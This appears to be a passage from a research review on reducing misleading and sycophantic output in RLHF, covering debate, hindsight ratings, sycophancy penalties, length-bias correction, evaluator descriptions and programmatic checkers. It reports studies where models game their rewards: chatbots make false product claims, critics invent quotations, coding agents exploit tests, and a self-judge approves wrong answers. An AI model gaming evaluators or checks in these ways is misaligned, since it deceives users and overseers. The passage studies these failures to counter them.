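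After being taught to recognise fabricated claims, the prosecutors could identify them almost perfectly when asked, but they used about as many forbidden strategies as before. They were still rewarded for whatever changed the listener's mind.

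## Ways to make misleading people pay less

A remedy for misleading output has to change either which responses earn reward or what the model learns from a faulty reward. The table groups the remedies by the training step they alter.

| What changes | Error it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The judgements | Evaluator error | Modelling error, and mistakes that an aid shares with the model |
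| The reward | Either error, for one trait that developers can measure | Every other trait |
| What the model knows about the evaluator | Neither, but the model can learn when to ignore them | Errors that no one has described |
| The source of the reward, from people to a program | Both, for whatever the program checks | Whatever the program does not check |

### Better judgements

Evaluators who can't see the evidence have to go by how convincing an argument sounds. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured how much different kinds of help benefit such evaluators. Their human judges answered difficult QuALITY questions about stories they hadn't read. Language models with access to the stories argued for an answer, and a tool marked every quotation that matched the text.

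| Help for the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer half the time | 78% |
| Two advisers, arguing for opposite answers | 88% |
| The full story | About 89% |

The last figure comes from the dataset's annotators and is probably a little low for the questions that Khan and colleagues chose. Even so, debate with verified quotations made up for most of the accuracy that judges lost by not having the text.

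The single adviser more closely matches RLHF, where an evaluator usually reads an argument with no one to challenge it. Khan and colleagues also made the advisers and debaters more persuasive, by best-of-N selection among other methods, and tested them on a language model judge. More persuasive single advisers made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. Results for AI debaters were less encouraging in an earlier study of the same task, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges in that study were 84% accurate when people debated and 74% accurate with one human adviser. With AI models, they were 78% accurate with debaters and 80% accurate with one adviser.

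Debate may help less when there is no text to quote from. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then to choose again after reading an AI debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while it stayed at about 50% in a group that had a single adviser instead. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. If that was the group's size, the 95% interval for the final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%, so the judges may have done no better than chance. They also had more room to improve, because they started with lower accuracy than the group with one adviser.

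Tools meant to help evaluators can also mislead them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini and showed different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with verbatim quotations raised this to 73.3%. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the verdict was right but hurt them when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall.

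In a later round with the same pool of raters, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores reduced it. The raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably because they had practised.

An assistant's advice is also least useful when the assistant is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5 mini's two most likely answers to questions where it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but GPT-5 mini alone scored 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points where its suggestion was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. An assistant that makes the same mistakes as the policy would therefore do little to help people notice them.

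None of these experiments trained a model on the improved judgements. Kenton and colleagues did, although their judge was a language model. A critic argued against each mathematics solution before the judge voted on it. If a share r of the votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher than without the critic, which closed almost half the gap to the peak reached by training with checked answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer. This stability may matter more than the two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

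The critic could exploit the judge as well. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when they showed the judge two solutions side by side, as RLHF usually does with labellers, than when they showed it one.

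### Feedback after the consequences

People often rate advice before they know how it will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. One chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had found out whether the product met their needs. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution can earn a good rating at the end of the conversation, but not once the customer knows the truth.

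During training, a language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. These outcomes did not depend on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot could raise a customer's expectations but not change what happened afterward. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
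| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 if the customer bought a product that failed their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid if they bought a suitable product. Both chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

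Hindsight reduces evaluator errors caused by false expectations if the outcome arrives quickly or a simulator can predict it. The method suits shopping, where a list of features is enough to tell whether a product was suitable, but the consequences of medical or career advice can take years to appear and have many causes. Hindsight can also miss harm from advice not to act. People in the study who bought nothing learned nothing more, so their second rating could not reflect the chatbot's mistake if it had wrongly put them off a good product. Because the training feedback came from simulated customers, the study also doesn't show how well real people's hindsight ratings would work for training.

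### Correcting the reward

Developers who can't remove a bias from the labels can try to subtract its effect from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops optimisation from making a model more sycophantic. They choose the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, considering only policies that agree with a user's false belief no more often than the starting model does.

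Under exponential reweighting, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies each of their weights by e^(−βλ). Optimisation then multiplies the odds of agreement by

e^(−βλ) × m₁/m₀

Agreement stays at its starting rate when this equals 1. Solving for λ gives the penalty:

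λ = max{0, (1/β) ln (m₁/m₀)}

The penalty is zero if optimisation would not have increased agreement anyway.

A uniform penalty on agreement is the smallest change that meets the constraint, as measured by KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy. One part of this divergence measures the change in the overall rate of agreement, and the other measures changes in the relative probabilities among agreeing responses and among correcting responses. The second part is zero because the penalty leaves those relative probabilities unchanged. The first part is as small as possible because the penalty lowers the rate of agreement only to the starting rate, which is the highest the constraint allows.

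In the earlier example, the reward favours agreement by ln 4. At β = 1, m₁/m₀ is 4, so the penalty is ln 4. At β = 2, m₁/m₀ is 16, so the penalty is half of ln 16, which is also ln 4. The penalty cancels the reward's preference in both cases, so a model that agreed 30% of the time before training still agrees 30% of the time afterwards. Without the penalty, it would agree 63% of the time at β = 1 and 87% at β = 2.

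The penalty depends on β when rewards vary among the agreeing responses. In the earlier example of tactful and absurd false answers, the average reward slightly favoured correction, so a developer who looked only at averages would apply no penalty. The formula instead gives a penalty of 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 4.

Even with the right penalty, training can make the model's false answers more persuasive. In that example, tactful answers made up 90% of the false agreement before training and more than 99% after training at β = 1, with or without the penalty. People might therefore accept more of the model's false answers even though it gives no more of them than before.

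To apply the penalty, someone must also know which users' beliefs are false and detect which responses agree with them. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes, because a response can endorse a belief through what it mentions and omits. Suppose the starting model agrees openly 20% of the time and by implication 10%, and both kinds of agreement score ln 4 more than a correction. Suppose also that the detector catches only open agreement. With a penalty of ln 4 and β = 2, open agreement falls to 8%, but implied agreement rises to 64%.

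Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This penalty keeps the average rate of agreement at its starting level, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. The researchers did not test either version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

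An earlier method, *ODIN* (2024), deals with length, which is much easier to measure than agreement. Its reward model produces two scores, and training fits their sum to people's choices. Extra terms in the training objective push one score to correlate with response length and the other not to. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the other.

The remaining score had a correlation of only −0.03 with length, and it predicted people's choices with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. But it still favored longer responses to some extent. When people preferred the shorter of two responses, the new reward model also scored it higher only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary model. The correlation covers responses to many different prompts, which may be why it doesn't show this preference for the longer of two responses to the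 same prompt.

In a small study, eight students preferred the resulting policies to others that wrote responses of similar length. The method reduces length bias whether it came from the labellers or the reward model, but it treats padding and useful detail alike. It also doesn't correct any other bias.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

Another approach keeps the faulty reward but tells the model what is wrong with the evaluator. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested this on one-digit addition. The model had to label a user's proposed answer as correct or incorrect, and the reward depended on s, the evaluator's suggestibility.

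| User's answer | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Incorrect | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | s |
| Right | Correct | The larger of 1 and s |
| Right | Incorrect | 0 |

During training, s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. Whenever it was above 1, accepting a wrong answer earned more reward than rejecting it. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, so the model could learn to indulge a suggestible evaluator and be accurate with a strict one. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, a case that never appeared in training.

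| | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without a description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with accurate descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

A false positive in this experiment is a wrong answer that the model accepts, so the figures don't measure whether people would be misled. The averages also combine two different outcomes. Across the nine training runs with accurate descriptions, the model learned to respond to the description in six and remained sycophantic in three. Training on the faulty reward without a description hardly changed the starting model, which was already very sycophantic. The method therefore reduced an existing bias, and the experiment can't show whether it would stop RLHF from creating one.

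Harris and colleagues also trained a model on politically slanted writing, with or without a label stating the slant. When they later asked for unbiased writing, the model trained with labels was even-handed 64.8% of the time, and the one trained without them 49.8%. The original model, before this training, was even-handed 82.0% of the time, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

The addition experiment was an easy case because the researchers had set the evaluator's suggestibility themselves, whereas developers can't describe a bias they haven't noticed. The model also needs to know the right answer, which is much more likely for one-digit sums than for the difficult questions on which people are easiest to mislead.

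### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace the evaluator and compute the reward by running tests on code, comparing a final answer with a known one, or verifying each step of a formal proof. This removes evaluator error and modelling error from whatever the program checks. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), such rewards have driven the recent progress of reasoning models.

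Automatic checks cover only part of what a developer wants. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* points out that the usual checks for mathematics and code show whether a model's answer is right, but not why the model gave it. They also don't reward clear working, so training for correctness alone can make solutions harder for people to follow.

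Models can exploit a weak check much as they exploit a weak evaluator. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes checkers that run only visible tests, or that treat a program's printed output as evidence that it works. Such a checker could give full reward to a program that only stores and prints the expected results. The paper recommends attacking the checker with automatically generated inputs before training begins, so that developers find the faults before the model does.

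*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues, who gave coding agents impossible tasks and found that they often exploited the tests. Cheating is easy to identify on such tasks because no honest solution can pass, but the results show only how a finished agent behaves. To find out whether a faulty reward taught the agent to cheat, researchers would have to train the same model with a better reward and compare the two.

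A checker's overall error rate, like a labeller's, is a poor guide to this risk. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites one study's argument that training may tolerate noisy checkers, and another's finding that systematic errors affect the outcome in ways the error rate does not predict.

Many important tasks have no such checker. Kenton and colleagues cite summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing competing values. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites evidence that rewards agree with the truth far less when a program can't verify the result. Developers then usually use a language model as the judge, which brings back evaluator error.

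A judge that can solve a problem itself may still check answers only roughly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward, and made it answer without reasoning first to keep its accuracy low. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were right. In a control run that rewarded matching the known answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient relative to the truth. Three judges from different model families, required to agree, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

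The order in which the judge worked made a much larger difference. When prompted to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, apparently because the proposed answer influenced its calculation. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that works independently and accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate.

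That error rate was about 7% in Zhou's experiment, where the judge was far better at the problems than the model it was judging. The protection is weaker when the judge is less capable than the model. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve only about 67% of its problems, so the same rule would guarantee only that it accepted at most about a third of wrong answers. That share would probably be larger on the hard problems where the solver was most likely to go wrong.
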